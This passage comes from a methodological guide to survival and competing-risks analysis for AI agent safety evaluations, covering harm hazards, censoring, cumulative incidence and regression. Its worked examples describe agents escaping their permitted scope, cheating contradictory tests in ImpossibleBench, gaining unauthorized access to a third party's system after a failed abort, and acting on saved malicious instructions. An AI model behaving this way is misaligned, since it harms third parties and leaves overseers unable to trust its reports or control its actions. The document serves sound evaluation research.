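An analyst who knows every episode's assigned limit can avoid this by using only the episodes assigned 20 steps, whatever happened in them. Kaplan and Meier call this the reduced-sample estimate. The episode with harm at step 14 must have had a limit of 20, but the other two harmful episodes may have had shorter limits. The reduced-sample estimate would therefore be 25%, 40% or 50%, depending on those two limits. It is unbiased but ignores the episodes with shorter limits, so it is usually a little less precise than the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

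Borgan's article *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* describes an equivalent calculation, due to Efron, that makes the role of censored episodes easier to see. Each of the ten episodes starts with a weight of 0.1. When two reach their limit at step 6, the analyst shares their combined weight of 0.2 equally among the seven that continue, which raises each to 0.1286. At step 10, the analyst shares the weight of two more censored episodes among the remaining four, which raises each to 0.1929. The weights of the three harms, 0.1, 0.1286 and 0.1929, add up to 0.421. The harm at step 14 counts nearly twice as much as the harm at step 4 because censoring had left fewer episodes under observation by then.

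### When the method changes the answer

If every episode has the same limit and nothing else censors any of them, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the harm rate at that limit equals the raw rate. With a limit of 20 for all ten episodes and the same three harms, survival would be 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 = 7/10, so the estimated harm rate would be the raw 30%. On a benchmark like this, the method only adds information about when the harms occurred.

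The method also gives no estimate beyond the longest observation, which is step 20 in the example. The harm rate with no limit could therefore be anywhere from 42.1% to 100%.

Rare harms cause the same problem. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) treats the number of responses sampled before the first unsafe one as a survival time. In its example, a model gives an unsafe response with probability one in a million and is tested with ten responses per prompt, so an evaluator would need about 100,000 prompts to expect a single unsafe response. With fewer prompts, the survival curve would most likely be a flat line at 1 that stops after ten responses.

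The method is useful when episodes have different limits or when evaluators lose episodes at random. Kaplan and Meier give an example in which 100 items are tested for two years. Of these, 70 fail in the first year and 15 in the second, which leaves 15% surviving. Another 1,000 items are tested for only one year, and 750 fail. Pooling both groups gives a first-year survival of 280/1,100, or 25.5%. Half of the 30 items that enter a second year survive it, so two-year survival is 25.5% × 50%, or 12.7%.

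The 1,000 extra items were tested for only one year, but they reduce the standard error of the two-year estimate from 3.6 to 2.4 percentage points. Many short agent runs can likewise improve an estimate that depends on a few long ones. Dropping the 250 extra items still working when their test ended would give a two-year survival estimate of 15/850, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result".

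Nagpal (2025), in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length*, tested the method on text that would be cut off by a language model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. The prompt and the reply share this window, so a long prompt leaves less room for the reply and each reply has its own limit. Nagpal simulated a 512-token window on complete chatbot conversations, so the true reply lengths were known, and used the method to estimate the share of replies no longer than 256 tokens.

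| Treatment of cut-off replies | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 0.491 | 0.491 |
| Dropped | 0.601 | 0.653 |
| Counted as complete | 0.527 | 0.598 |
| Kaplan–Meier | 0.480 | 0.466 |

Kaplan–Meier came closest on both sets, but its estimate was slightly too low each time, possibly because reply length is related to prompt length. If long prompts tended to get shorter replies, the method would instead overestimate length, because the replies that the window cuts off early would have ended sooner than those still under observation. An agent evaluation would have the same problem if tasks with long instructions left the agent fewer tokens and were also more or less dangerous than the rest. The event in Nagpal's study is the end of a reply, so the results support the method in general but provide no evidence about harm.

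### Uncertainty, numbers at risk and repeated tasks

Greenwood's formula estimates the variance of the survival curve:

Var(Ŝ(t)) = Ŝ(t)² × Σ dⱼ / (rⱼ(rⱼ − dⱼ)), summed over all harm times up to t

For the ten episodes, the sum is 1/90 + 1/42 + 1/12 = 0.118. Multiplying by 0.579² gives a variance of 0.0396 and a standard error of 0.199. A simple 95% interval for harm by step 20, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 3% to 81%. Borgan recommends calculating the interval on a transformed scale, the logarithm of minus the logarithm of survival, which works better in small samples and cannot produce limits below 0% or above 100%. This interval runs from 15% to 85%. The example only illustrates the arithmetic, since ten episodes are far too few to measure an agent's risk.

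The harm at step 14 contributes 70% of the sum, because only four episodes were still at risk. A curve can be precise at early steps and very imprecise at later ones, even though the line looks the same. A table of the numbers at risk, printed below the plot, lets readers see where this happens. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* suggests ending the plot once fewer than five patients remain at risk in any group. By that rule, the example's curve should stop before step 14, so the plot should not show the 42.1%.

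Greenwood's formula also assumes that episodes are independent. Agent evaluations often run each task several times, and repeats of the same task tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose an evaluation runs 50 tasks 20 times each, and the correlation between repeats of a task is 0.2. The variance of the raw harm rate is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be for independent episodes, so the 1,000 episodes give the same precision as about 208 independent ones.

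The usual remedy is a clustered bootstrap. The analyst repeatedly draws tasks at random with replacement, keeping each task's episodes together, recalculates the curve each time, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. *Many Steps into One*, a study of stale shortcuts in agent memory, used this approach to compare rules for retiring a shortcut. On 156 stale shortcuts, a simple vote counter took 61 times as many uses to retire them as a rule based on likelihood ratios. The 95% interval for this ratio was 45 to 87 when the researchers resampled the 49 question templates, and 31 to 93 when they resampled the three sequences of edits that made the shortcuts stale. The second interval is rough because there were only three sequences.

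Evaluators should assign random limits within each task. If an evaluator instead gives dangerous tasks short limits and safe tasks long ones, the episodes still at risk at late steps come mostly from safe tasks, and the curve underestimates late harm.

A Kaplan–Meier curve covers only the first harm in each episode. For evaluations that let the agent continue after that harm, *Visualising harms in publications of randomised controlled trials* recommends the mean cumulative function, which estimates the average number of harms per participant up to each point in time.

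### Restricted mean survival time

Evaluators sometimes want a single number for how long an agent runs before it does harm. Averaging the harm times leaves out every episode without a harm, and the full mean depends on what happens after the last observation. Restricted mean survival time avoids both problems by averaging the time to harm with a cap at some step L, so an episode that is harm-free at L counts as L steps. It equals the area under the survival curve up to L. For the ten episodes with L = 20:

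4 × 1 + 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.771 + 6 × 0.579 = 15.8 steps

The plain average of the ten observed lengths is 11.9 steps, because it treats an episode cut off at step 6 as if harm had occurred there. Kaplan and Meier advise reporting survival at L beside the restricted mean. Here the restricted mean is 15.8 steps out of a possible 20, and survival at L, the share of episodes still free of harm at the end, is 57.9%.

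The difference can be much larger when most cases are censored, which explains the sevenfold to eightfold gap in *Many Steps into One*. One vote-counting rule had left 63.5% of its 1,954 stale shortcuts in service when the test stream ended. The plain average delay before retirement was 363 uses, while the restricted mean, capped at 10,000 uses, was 3,014. For a second rule, with 53.6% still in service, the figures were 366 and 2,569.

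The Kaplan–Meier medians were only 375 and 211 uses, so half of the stale shortcuts disappeared fairly quickly, and a long tail accounts for most of the mean. An evaluator who reported only the median would miss that tail.

These restricted means assume that a shortcut for an unpopular question would have taken about as many uses to retire as one for a popular question. The stream ended after a fixed number of queries, so shortcuts for unpopular questions had few uses before observation stopped. Small samples are also a problem. In the comparison on 156 shortcuts, the likelihood-ratio rule had a restricted mean of 44 to 92 uses for four of the five language models but 942 for the fifth. That model had only 11 stale shortcuts, and one that stayed in service for a long time produced the high figure.

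### Regression on steps

A survival curve describes one group of episodes. Discrete-time hazard regression can estimate how the hazard varies with the model, the prompt or the available tools. It uses one row of data for each step of each episode, marked 1 if the first harm occurred at that step and 0 otherwise. The ten episodes in the example give 119 rows, three of them marked 1. A censored episode contributes zeros up to its last step and no rows after it.

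The probability of an episode's whole record is the product of the probabilities of its rows, so ordinary logistic regression on the rows estimates the hazard:

ln(hᵢ(t) / (1 − hᵢ(t))) = αₜ + Xᵢβ

The left side is the log-odds of harm at step t in episode i. The term αₜ is the baseline for that step, Xᵢ contains the episode's features, and β measures how much each feature raises or lowers the log-odds. Without features, the fitted hazard at each step is d/r, and the product of 1 − d/r over the steps up to t is the Kaplan–Meier curve at t.

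Because each step has its own baseline, β compares agents at the same step even if they ran under different limits. When there are few harms, most steps have none, so the regression cannot estimate a separate baseline for those steps. Analysts then group neighbouring steps or fit a smooth curve to the baseline. They also need standard errors that account for repeated tasks.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* applies this regression to 84,540 runs by models from eight families. The event is an early reward claim, which the rules allow, rather than a harm. The set-up copies the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waits or eats its marshmallow. Eating ends the run, and an agent that waits through all 20 steps receives two marshmallows. The researchers varied the assigned persona's age and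 level of craving, whether the agent saw its peers' choices, and whether questioning itself before deciding was required or optional.

The study reports that 17.6% of agents claimed early. The 14,025 early claims are 16.6% of all runs, so the 17.6% appears to be an average that weights every combination of model and condition equally. Since all runs had the same limit and could not end any other way, the Kaplan–Meier estimate at step 20 equals the raw share of runs with an early claim. The curve also shows when agents claimed. In 6.2% of runs they did so at the first step, while the hazard over the remaining steps averaged about 0.7% per step.

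Bogdanov and colleagues report a restricted mean of 16.47 steps across all agents and a median of about 17 steps among those that claimed early, but these figures are inconsistent. Their logs number the steps from 0 to 19, so the 82.4% of agents that did not claim early contribute about 15.7 steps to the restricted mean. The early claimers contribute the remaining 0.8 steps, which means they claimed after an average of under 5 steps. If their median were 17, that average would be at least 8.5, so the early claims must have come much sooner than the reported median.

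The regression results are odds ratios, which state how many times higher the odds of claiming are at a given step.

| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Child persona vs adult | 8.65 |
| Senior persona vs adult | 5.60 |
| No stated craving vs craving | 0.24 |
| Self-questioning required vs optional | 1.10 |
| Isolated vs seeing peers' choices | 0.99 |

If an adult persona had a 1% hazard at some step, an otherwise identical child persona would have a hazard of about 8%. Requiring the agent to question itself made early claims slightly more likely, and seeing peers' choices had no detectable effect. The regression assumes that each odds ratio is the same at every step. But in some models the child and craving personas mainly increased claims in the first two or three steps, so the child persona's odds ratio of 8.65 averages a stronger early effect with a weaker later one. Letting the persona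 effect vary by step would separate the early and later effects.

The hazard also changed differently over time in each model. It stayed low throughout for GPT-4o-mini, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite made most of its early claims in the first few steps. For Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, the hazard spiked early and rose again over roughly the last six steps. A test that stopped halfway would have missed that second rise. But the prompts told agents how many of the 20 minutes had passed, so the rise may depend on how close the announced end was rather than on the number of steps taken. Repeating the test with an announced limit of 40 minutes would distinguish the two explanations.

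## Completion, refusal and other endings that compete with harm

The inbox-watching agent in the Kaplan–Meier example had no task to finish, so its episodes could end only in harm or at a limit. Most agents do finish their tasks. Completion and final refusal are competing events, so the probability of harm depends on how soon they occur as well as on how dangerous each step is.

### Cumulative incidence

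Each kind of ending has its own hazard, which statisticians call a *cause-specific hazard*. It is the probability that an episode ends in that way at a given step, given that it was still running when the step began. Let e(t) be the hazard of harm at step t, and let h(t) now be the total hazard, the sum of the hazards of harm, completion, refusal and error. (Earlier formulas used h for the hazard of harm alone.)

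As the section on limits showed, each step adds the share of episodes still running, R, times the hazard of harm. An episode is still running only if it has avoided every kind of ending at every earlier step, so

R(t − 1) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t − 1))

Adding up the steps gives the cumulative incidence:

F(K) = Σ e(t) × R(t − 1), summed over t = 1 to K

If the hazards are the same at every step, R(t − 1) is (1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹, and the sum is a geometric series:

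F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

The bracket is the probability that the episode has ended by step K, and e/h is the share of endings that are harms. The example agent has a 1% hazard of harm and a total hazard of 5%, so one in five endings is a harm. Replacing e with the hazard of completion or error gives the cumulative incidence of those endings.

| Limit K | Harm | Completion | Error | Still running |
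|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.7% | 32.2% | 10.7% | 46.3% |
| 50 | 18.5% | 55.4% | 18.5% | 7.7% |

Each row adds up to 100%, apart from rounding. Publishing the whole row instead of only the harm rate lets readers see whether a low rate comes from finished tasks, refusals, crashes or runs that were still going.

### The Aalen–Johansen estimator

The Aalen–Johansen estimator calculates the same sum from logs, and it can handle episodes with different limits:

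F̂(t) = Σ Ŝ(tⱼ − 1) × dⱼ / rⱼ, summed over all harm times tⱼ up to t

As before, dⱼ is the number of harms at step tⱼ and rⱼ is the number of episodes at risk. Ŝ(tⱼ − 1) is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of episodes still running just before that step, with every kind of ending counted as the event.

Suppose an evaluator runs ten episodes of an invoice task, each with a randomly assigned limit of 10 or 20 steps. Three end in harm, four end in completion and three reach their step limit.

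| Step | At risk | What happened | Running before | Added to harm | Harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 completion | 1.000 | – | 0% |
| 4 | 9 | 1 harm | 0.900 | 0.900 × 1/9 = 0.100 | 10.0% |
| 6 | 8 | 1 completion | 0.800 | – | 10.0% |
| 8 | 7 | 1 completion | 0.700 | – | 10.0% |
| 9 | 6 | 1 harm | 0.600 | 0.600 × 1/6 = 0.100 | 20.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 2 reach their limit | 0.500 | – | 20.0% |
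| 14 | 3 | 1 harm | 0.500 | 0.500 × 1/3 = 0.167 | 36.7% |
| 16 | 2 | 1 completion | 0.333 | – | 36.7% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 reaches its limit | 0.167 | – | 36.7% |

A completion lowers the estimated share of episodes still running, which leaves a smaller share that can later end in harm. An episode that reaches its limit reduces only the number at risk, as in the Kaplan–Meier method. By step 20, an estimated 36.7% of episodes have ended in harm, 46.7% have ended in completion and 16.7% are still running.

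The raw harm rate of 3/10, or 30%, is again too low because two episodes stopped at step 10. The Kaplan–Meier estimate with completions treated as censoring is 1 − (8/9 × 5/6 × 2/3), or 50.6%, which is too high.

If every episode has the same limit and nothing else censors them, the Aalen–Johansen estimate equals the raw share of episodes with a harm. Many benchmarks meet this condition, so their raw share is already a sound estimate of cumulative incidence, and using Kaplan–Meier instead would make the estimate worse.

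### What Kaplan–Meier estimates when tasks finish

If we treat completions and errors as censoring, one minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate for the example agent is 1 − 0.99ᴷ at K steps. This gives 14.0% at 15 steps and 39.5% at 50, compared with cumulative incidences of harm of 10.7% and 18.5%. With no step limit, the Kaplan–Meier figure approaches 100%, although only 20% of this agent's episodes would ever include a harm.

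The 39.5% is a net risk, the probability of harm within 50 steps if tasks never finished, software never crashed, and every step kept its 1% hazard of harm. Efron's weighting, described earlier, shows where the extra harm comes from. When an episode completes at step 8, Kaplan–Meier passes its weight to the episodes that continue. This treats the finished agent, which has shut down, as if it were still working and just as likely to do harm as the agents still running.

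Estimating net risk also requires assuming that completed runs, had they continued, would have had the same risk of harm as runs still going. The logs cannot be used to test this, because these runs end at completion. Completed tasks may have been the easy ones, and an agent forced to keep working on them might have done less harm than one struggling with a full drive. Cumulative incidence does not need this assumption, because it treats completed runs as finished.

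### A faster agent looks safer

Suppose a developer improves the example agent so that it completes its task with probability 10% at each step instead of 3%. The hazards of harm and error both stay at 1%. The total hazard is now 12%, so the cumulative incidence of harm by step 50 is

(0.01/0.12) × (1 − 0.88⁵⁰) = 8.3%

The harm rate has fallen by more than half, from 18.5%, although no step has become safer.

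| | Original agent | Faster agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of harm per step | 1% | 1% |
| Harm by step 50 of one task | 18.5% | 8.3% |
| Task completed by step 50 | 55.4% | 83.2% |
| Harms per 1,000 steps of continuous work | 10 | 10 |
| Tasks completed per 1,000 steps | 30 | 100 |

If each user has one task, the improvement in safety is real, because the agent spends fewer steps with access to the mailbox and the shared drive, and fewer users lose files. In an office with 1,000 tasks and no step limit, the original agent would do harm in 200 tasks and the faster agent in about 83.

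If each agent starts another task as soon as the last one ends, the advantage disappears in harms per day. Both agents work all the time and have a 1% hazard at every step, so each has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, chance of at least one harm in 50 steps. This equals the net risk, which in this setting describes a situation that actually occurs.

The match depends on the hazard being the same at every step. If most harm occurs late in long tasks, a series of short tasks is safer than the Kaplan–Meier curve suggests, because each new task starts at the low early hazard. To measure the risk of continuous work, an evaluator should test the agent on a queue of tasks.

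Completion must also be genuine, because an agent that falsely declares success after two steps gains the same advantage as one that works quickly. Bouke therefore uses a separate code for runs ended by an unverified claim of completion.

### Choosing the estimand

Medical researchers face the same choice when patients stop taking a drug or switch to another during a trial. Under the international guideline E9(R1), ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), investigators should define what they want to estimate before they design the trial. The definition should include how they will treat each *intercurrent event*, which is an event after treatment begins that affects how to interpret the measurements or whether they exist.

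Under the guideline's *treatment-policy strategy*, investigators use the outcome whether or not the intercurrent event occurs. An agent evaluation could apply this strategy to refusals that don't end the run by counting any harm that follows. The strategy generally doesn't work for events such as death, after which the outcome can't be measured, and it has the same problem with an agent that shuts down on completion.

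A *hypothetical strategy* instead uses the outcome that would have occurred without the event. Net risk is an estimand of this kind. ICH cautions that some hypothetical scenarios are likely to be of more interest than others. A scenario in which the test server never crashes is easy to justify because the developer may deploy the agent on better servers, but one in which no task ever finishes is relevant mainly to an agent with endless work.

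The strategy can differ between events, and even between causes of the same event. For example, ICH separates patients who stop treatment because of side effects from those who stop because the drug isn't working. The earlier distinction between crashes caused by a flaky test server and crashes that will also happen in real use is likewise based on cause. The guideline treats administrative censoring as a missing-data problem rather than an intercurrent event, to be handled in the analysis once the estimand is settled.

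For the example agent, the choice matters more as the limit rises.

| Estimand | Completions | Errors | By step 15 | By step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of one task as tested | Competing | Competing | 10.7% | 18.5% |
| Risk of one task without errors | Competing | Censoring | 11.4% | 21.8% |
| Risk of work that never ends | Censoring | Censoring | 14.0% | 39.5% |

The last two rows assume that the episodes removed by censoring would have had the same hazards as those that continued.

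### How large the errors are in clinical trials

The best evidence on how much the choice of estimator matters in practice comes from medicine. Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2021), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, compared common estimates of the risk of side effects. Ten organisations ran shared code on their own data from 17 randomized trials, with 186 types of adverse event, and sent back only summary results. The analysis covered the first adverse event of each type in patients who received the experimental treatment.

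Competing events included death and other events in the course of the disease or treatment that ended the recording of side effects, such as stopping the drug early. The researchers divided each estimate by the Aalen–Johansen estimate and averaged the ratios.

| Estimator | Average ratio to Aalen–Johansen |
|---|---|
| Share of patients with the event | 0.97 |
| One minus Kaplan–Meier | 1.21 |
| Event rate converted to a probability, ignoring competing events | 2.10 |
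| Event rate converted to a probability, including competing events | 1.13 |
| Aalen–Johansen with death as the only competing event | 1.17 |

The third method counts events per day of observation and assumes that patients remain at risk throughout. An agent evaluator would make the same mistake if they concluded from a rate of one harm per 100 steps that a 50-step limit gives a risk of about 40%. The fifth row shows that a good estimator is not enough if the analyst omits some competing events.

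Some individual errors were much larger than the average. One type of adverse event affected three of 274 patients, or 1.1%. The Aalen–Johansen estimate of its risk was 3.7%, while the one-minus-Kaplan–Meier estimate was 20.8%, more than five times as high. Estimates based on three events are very imprecise, and the 95% interval for that ratio ran from 1.8 to 17. But treating competing events as censoring can only raise the estimated risk.

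The simple share did well on average because competing events often came early in these trials and censoring came late. It did poorly where censoring was heavy. For one type of event in a trial arm of 752 patients, 63% of whom were censored, the simple share was 5.9% and the Aalen–Johansen estimate was 10.9%. Twelve of the 17 trials were in cancer, where patients often die or stop treatment, so the average ratios may not carry over to other fields. Stegherr and colleagues measured error against the Aalen–Johansen estimate rather than the true risk, which is unknown.

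Agent evaluations in which all episodes share the same limit have less censoring than these trials, which favours using the simple share. They can also have many completions, which make the Kaplan–Meier estimate worse. For the example agent at step 50, that estimate overstates the observed risk by a factor of 2.1.

The errors do not reliably cancel when an analyst compares two groups. In the project's summary paper, Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024) report that one minus Kaplan–Meier understated the ratio of risks between trial arms by up to a factor of four. They also reviewed six drug safety guidelines and found that none mentions competing events. E9(R1) does not discuss competing events either, so they consider it unclear which of its strategies should apply.

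### Regression with competing events

Two kinds of regression give different results when comparing the original and faster agents. *Cause-specific regression* models the hazard of harm among episodes still running. It can use the one-row-per-step data described earlier, with each episode's rows ending when the episode completes. Both agents have a 1% hazard of harm at every step, so the estimated odds ratio between them would be close to 1.

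*Fine–Gray regression*, which Jason Fine and Robert Gray introduced in 1999, models a different hazard. Its denominator includes every episode that has not had a harm, even those that have already completed:

h*(t) = (F(t) − F(t − 1)) / (1 − F(t − 1))

Completed episodes stay in the denominator of the Fine–Gray hazard but can never enter the numerator, so the hazard is lower for an agent that finishes quickly. It is 1% for both agents at step 1, but at step 15 it is 0.54% for the original agent and 0.18% for the faster one. Fine–Gray regression would therefore show less risk for the faster agent. That agent does cause harm in a smaller share of tasks, but its risk at each step is no lower.

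The standard Fine–Gray model also assumes that the ratio between the two hazards is constant. Here the ratio falls from 1 at step 1 to 0.33 at step 15 and 0.02 at step 50, so a single fitted ratio would describe it poorly. Comparing the two cumulative incidence curves at the limits that matter is easier to interpret.

Cause-specific regression is better for finding out whether a change in training or instructions made the agent's actions less dangerous. The analyst should run a second regression for completion and a third for refusal, because all three hazards can affect the final harm rate. Rufibach and colleagues likewise recommend analysing the effects on all the competing events.

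In their own data, they graded the difference between trial arms as none, minor, considerable or major for 94 types of adverse event that occurred at least ten times in each arm. A ratio of cause-specific hazards and a ratio of Aalen–Johansen risks gave the same grade for 64 types and different grades for the other 30. Neither ratio was wrong in those 30 cases, because they measure different things.

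### Completion, safe stopping and scope escape

Bouke applies a competing-risks model directly to agents that exceed their authority. An agent makes a series of attempts at a task, and three endings compete. *Authorized completion* means finishing within the permitted scope. *Safe stopping* means declaring the task infeasible or handing it to a human, then taking no further action. *Scope escape* means taking an action with an effect outside the permitted scope. A monitor that can stop the run adds a fourth ending, which the next section covers.

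An out-of-scope attempt that the environment blocks does not end the run. This allows the model to split the hazard of escape into two factors:

e(t) = a(t) × b(t)

The *attempt disposition*, a, is the probability that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt at that point. The *environment yield*, b, is the probability that such an attempt takes effect. Suppose the invoice agent tries to delete something it shouldn't at 2% of steps, and file permissions block half of these attempts. The hazard of harm is then 1%, as in the running example. If a customer installs the agent on a drive with no such permissions, its disposition stays the same, but the hazard doubles to 2% and the harm rate within 15 steps rises from 10.7% to 20.2%.

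Few evaluations record blocked attempts separately, but some results show that leaving them out can greatly understate how often models attempt prohibited actions. In figures from Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) that Bouke reanalyses, one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. In another evaluation, 23 of 25 runs included a prohibited attempt and three succeeded. Counting only successful attempts would give rates of 41% and 12% and hide how common attempts were in both cases.

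The split does not cleanly separate the agent from its environment. A blocked agent may give up or try something else, so changing the permissions can also change how often it makes attempts. Bouke therefore presents a and b as measurements in a particular context.

The constant-hazard formula for F(K) also gives the largest limit that keeps the risk of escape at or below a chosen tolerance, ε:

K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

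For the example agent and a tolerance of 10%, this is ln(0.5)/ln(0.95) = 13.5, so the largest limit that meets the tolerance is 13 steps. If the tolerance is at least e/h, which is 20% here, no limit is necessary. The faster agent never exceeds 8.3%, so it meets a 10% tolerance at any limit. The calculation is valid only if the agent behaves the same way under every limit and its hazards stay constant. A later section covers these assumptions.

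The relative likelihood of different endings does not alone determine the risk of escape within a limited number of attempts. Bouke compares two agents that are each as likely to escape as to complete the task at any attempt. If both hazards are 1%, the risk of escape within ten attempts is 9.2%. If both are 10%, the risk is 44.6%, because far more runs end within ten attempts.

On an impossible task, the hazard of authorized completion is zero, so the agent stays exposed for longer. With no completions and no limit, the example agent would do harm in half of its episodes and hit an error in the other half. If it also stopped safely with probability 3% per step, harm would fall back to 20%. Safe stopping therefore lowers the harm rate on impossible tasks as much as completion does on feasible ones.

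An OpenAI incident report that Bouke reanalyses fits this pattern. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in one evaluation, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board came from that group. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as a task that some model had solved. Longer exposure and a higher hazard at each attempt could each explain part of that ratio, but the report does not give the number of attempts, so the two effects cannot be separated.

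### When the agent has a way to stop

Whether an agent can stop safely depends partly on the evaluation software. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. An agent could pass only by violating the specification, so every pass counted as cheating. The instructions told agents to put the specification first and to stop and explain if they found faulty tests. But in the main experiment, the software required a fixed number of turns and returned feedback after each failed submission.

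The researchers then let agents flag a task for human attention, which ended the run immediately. On 349 tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. GPT-5 had cheated slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.1, whose rate was about 50%, but with the option to stop, it cheated far less often than Claude Opus 4.1.

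The option may have worked by ending runs before the agent cheated, without changing the hazard of cheating at each attempt, or by making the agent less inclined to cheat while it was still working. Bouke points out that we can't tell from the published totals which explanation is right.

By a rough calculation, the first explanation would require GPT-5 to flag the task with a probability of about 75% at each submission. If a run allows ten submissions and the agent is equally likely to cheat at each, a total cheating rate of 54% implies a hazard of about 7.5% per submission. Flagging would have to be that frequent to bring the total down to 9% without changing the hazard. Most flags would then come at the first opportunity, which could be checked against their step numbers in the logs.

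The second explanation is also plausible because the new option came with new instructions, and these models are sensitive to wording. On a different set of contradictory coding tasks, stricter instructions alone reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. A controlled test would give both groups the same instructions about faulty tasks and vary only whether flagging ends the run.

For someone deploying the agent, the 9% rate is relevant if the product has a working button for handing over to a human, and the 54% rate if the agent has to keep going. Zhong and colleagues report that GPT-5 performed only slightly worse on the original, solvable benchmark, so it was not flagging everything.

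Sometimes an exit exists but fails, as it did for the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned in the first section. According to Anthropic's September 2026 account, the model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognized that it could no longer complete the task and issued the abort command, which did not work. It later gained access to a third party's system, and the session ended only when it ran out of tokens.

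With a working abort command, this episode would have ended in a safe stop before the unauthorized access. Because the command failed, the first ending recorded in Bouke's model is a scope escape. Bouke therefore separates the probability that the agent *tries* to stop from the hazard of stopping, which was zero here because none of the attempts worked. A single episode is little evidence of how often the model would do harm, but it does show that evaluators should check that the abort command works before counting the absence of a safe stop against the agent.

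A refusal is a competing event only if it is final. Bouke cites *HopRefusalBench* (2026), which gave ten search agents up to eight searches per question. Searching led the agents to abandon 20.4% to 67.3% of their initially correct refusals, depending on the model. An evaluation that ended those runs at the first refusal would have counted them as safe stops.

### What the first ending hides

Recording only one outcome per run can hide harm that the evaluator saw. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of model and agent software on 328 office tasks containing hostile content, and judged safety and completion separately. Of 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68.0%) were unsafe, and 4,344 of those also completed the task. A log that kept one status per run and gave completion priority would have counted only 117 runs (1.8%) as unsafe.

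An agent can do harm at step 7 and complete its task at step 9. This is consistent with the competing-risks model, because completion only prevents a first harm that would have come later. The first event should be recorded as (7, harm). When the harmful action also completes the task, as with the dangerous spa booking in *SEAM*, the evaluator needs a rule that harm takes priority.

Stopping an episode at the first harm hides any later ones. Suppose two versions of the example agent are both allowed to continue after doing harm. In the first, the hazard of another harm stays at 1% per step. In the second, it rises to 20%, perhaps because the agent has begun clearing out a folder. With a 15-step limit, both versions do harm in 107 of 1,000 episodes, but the first causes about 114 harms in total and the second about 250.

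Stopping an episode at the first harm also makes minor harms compete with severe ones. If the evaluation stops when the agent opens a private file, nobody learns whether the agent would then have sent it to a stranger. The measured rate of severe harm is therefore lower than the rate in a deployment where nothing stops the agent after the minor harm. An evaluator can avoid this by letting the run continue and recording the time of the first severe harm separately.

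Evaluators can also observe recovery only if the run continues. In one incident Anthropic investigated, an internal research model stopped an attack when it realized that its target was real. A log that ended at the first unauthorized access would not have included this. But when the investigators reran the model from that point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of cases, so the original recovery was probably luck. Measuring recovery requires repeated runs and a statistical model with more than one stage, in which an agent that has caused harm can then stop, repair the damage or do more harm.

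Ending an episode at task completion hides harm that occurs later. The invoice agent might leave a private folder open to anyone with a link, and a stranger might find it a week later. Clinical trials have a similar gap when they stop recording side effects soon after a patient stops treatment. Stegherr and colleagues note that trials must follow patients beyond that point to estimate risk regardless of whether treatment continues. Agent evaluators similarly need to keep the test environment running after the agent declares success, and check for open links, scheduled jobs and altered records.

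Some delayed harms appear only in the next task. One of the nine kinds of harm in *AGENTS4D* is persistent contamination, such as a malicious instruction that the agent saves to its memory. The benchmark can detect the saved instruction, but every run starts from a fresh state, so it cannot measure how the agent would act on it later. To measure that, an evaluation would need to carry the memory over into a second task and count the harms there.

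## Errors, timeouts and monitor stops that depend on risk

The Kaplan–Meier and Aalen–Johansen methods are sound only if censored episodes would have had the same risk as those that continued. Many crashes and forced stops break this condition, because they depend on what the agent was doing or reading.

### How each kind of stop selects episodes

An agent has to write its tool calls in a fixed format, and some evaluations end the run when the software cannot read one. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) treat such a failure as evidence that the agent was struggling with the task or the tools in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*. If these runs had continued, the later risk could have been higher, if struggling agents try reckless shortcuts, or lower, because an agent that cannot write a valid command cannot delete much.

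Context overflow ends a run when the conversation and tool results no longer fit in the model's context window. It mainly removes runs in which the agent read a lot or kept repeating itself. The agent may also have lost track of its instructions in these runs.

Timeouts are harder to classify. A 30-minute limit is administrative if the analyst measures harm per minute. If the analyst counts steps instead, the same limit cuts off episodes with slow commands after fewer steps. An agent that searches an entire shared drive might reach step 8 in the time another takes to reach step 40, and the two agents may not be equally dangerous. Analysing the data in minutes avoids this problem.

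Companies that serve models also screen requests and block some of them. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) had models play a question game over sets of encyclopedia abstracts. Z.ai's filter rejected every prompt that contained 1,024 abstracts, and Moonshot's rejected prompts with 512 or 1,024, while smaller sets passed. A longer prompt is more likely to include a paragraph that triggers the filter. An agent's context also grows as it works, so a filter like this is more likely to stop long episodes than short ones. Moonshot's filter was also inconsistent. It let one prompt through twice and then blocked it ten times in a row, and one of the eight games with 1,024 abstracts finished normally.

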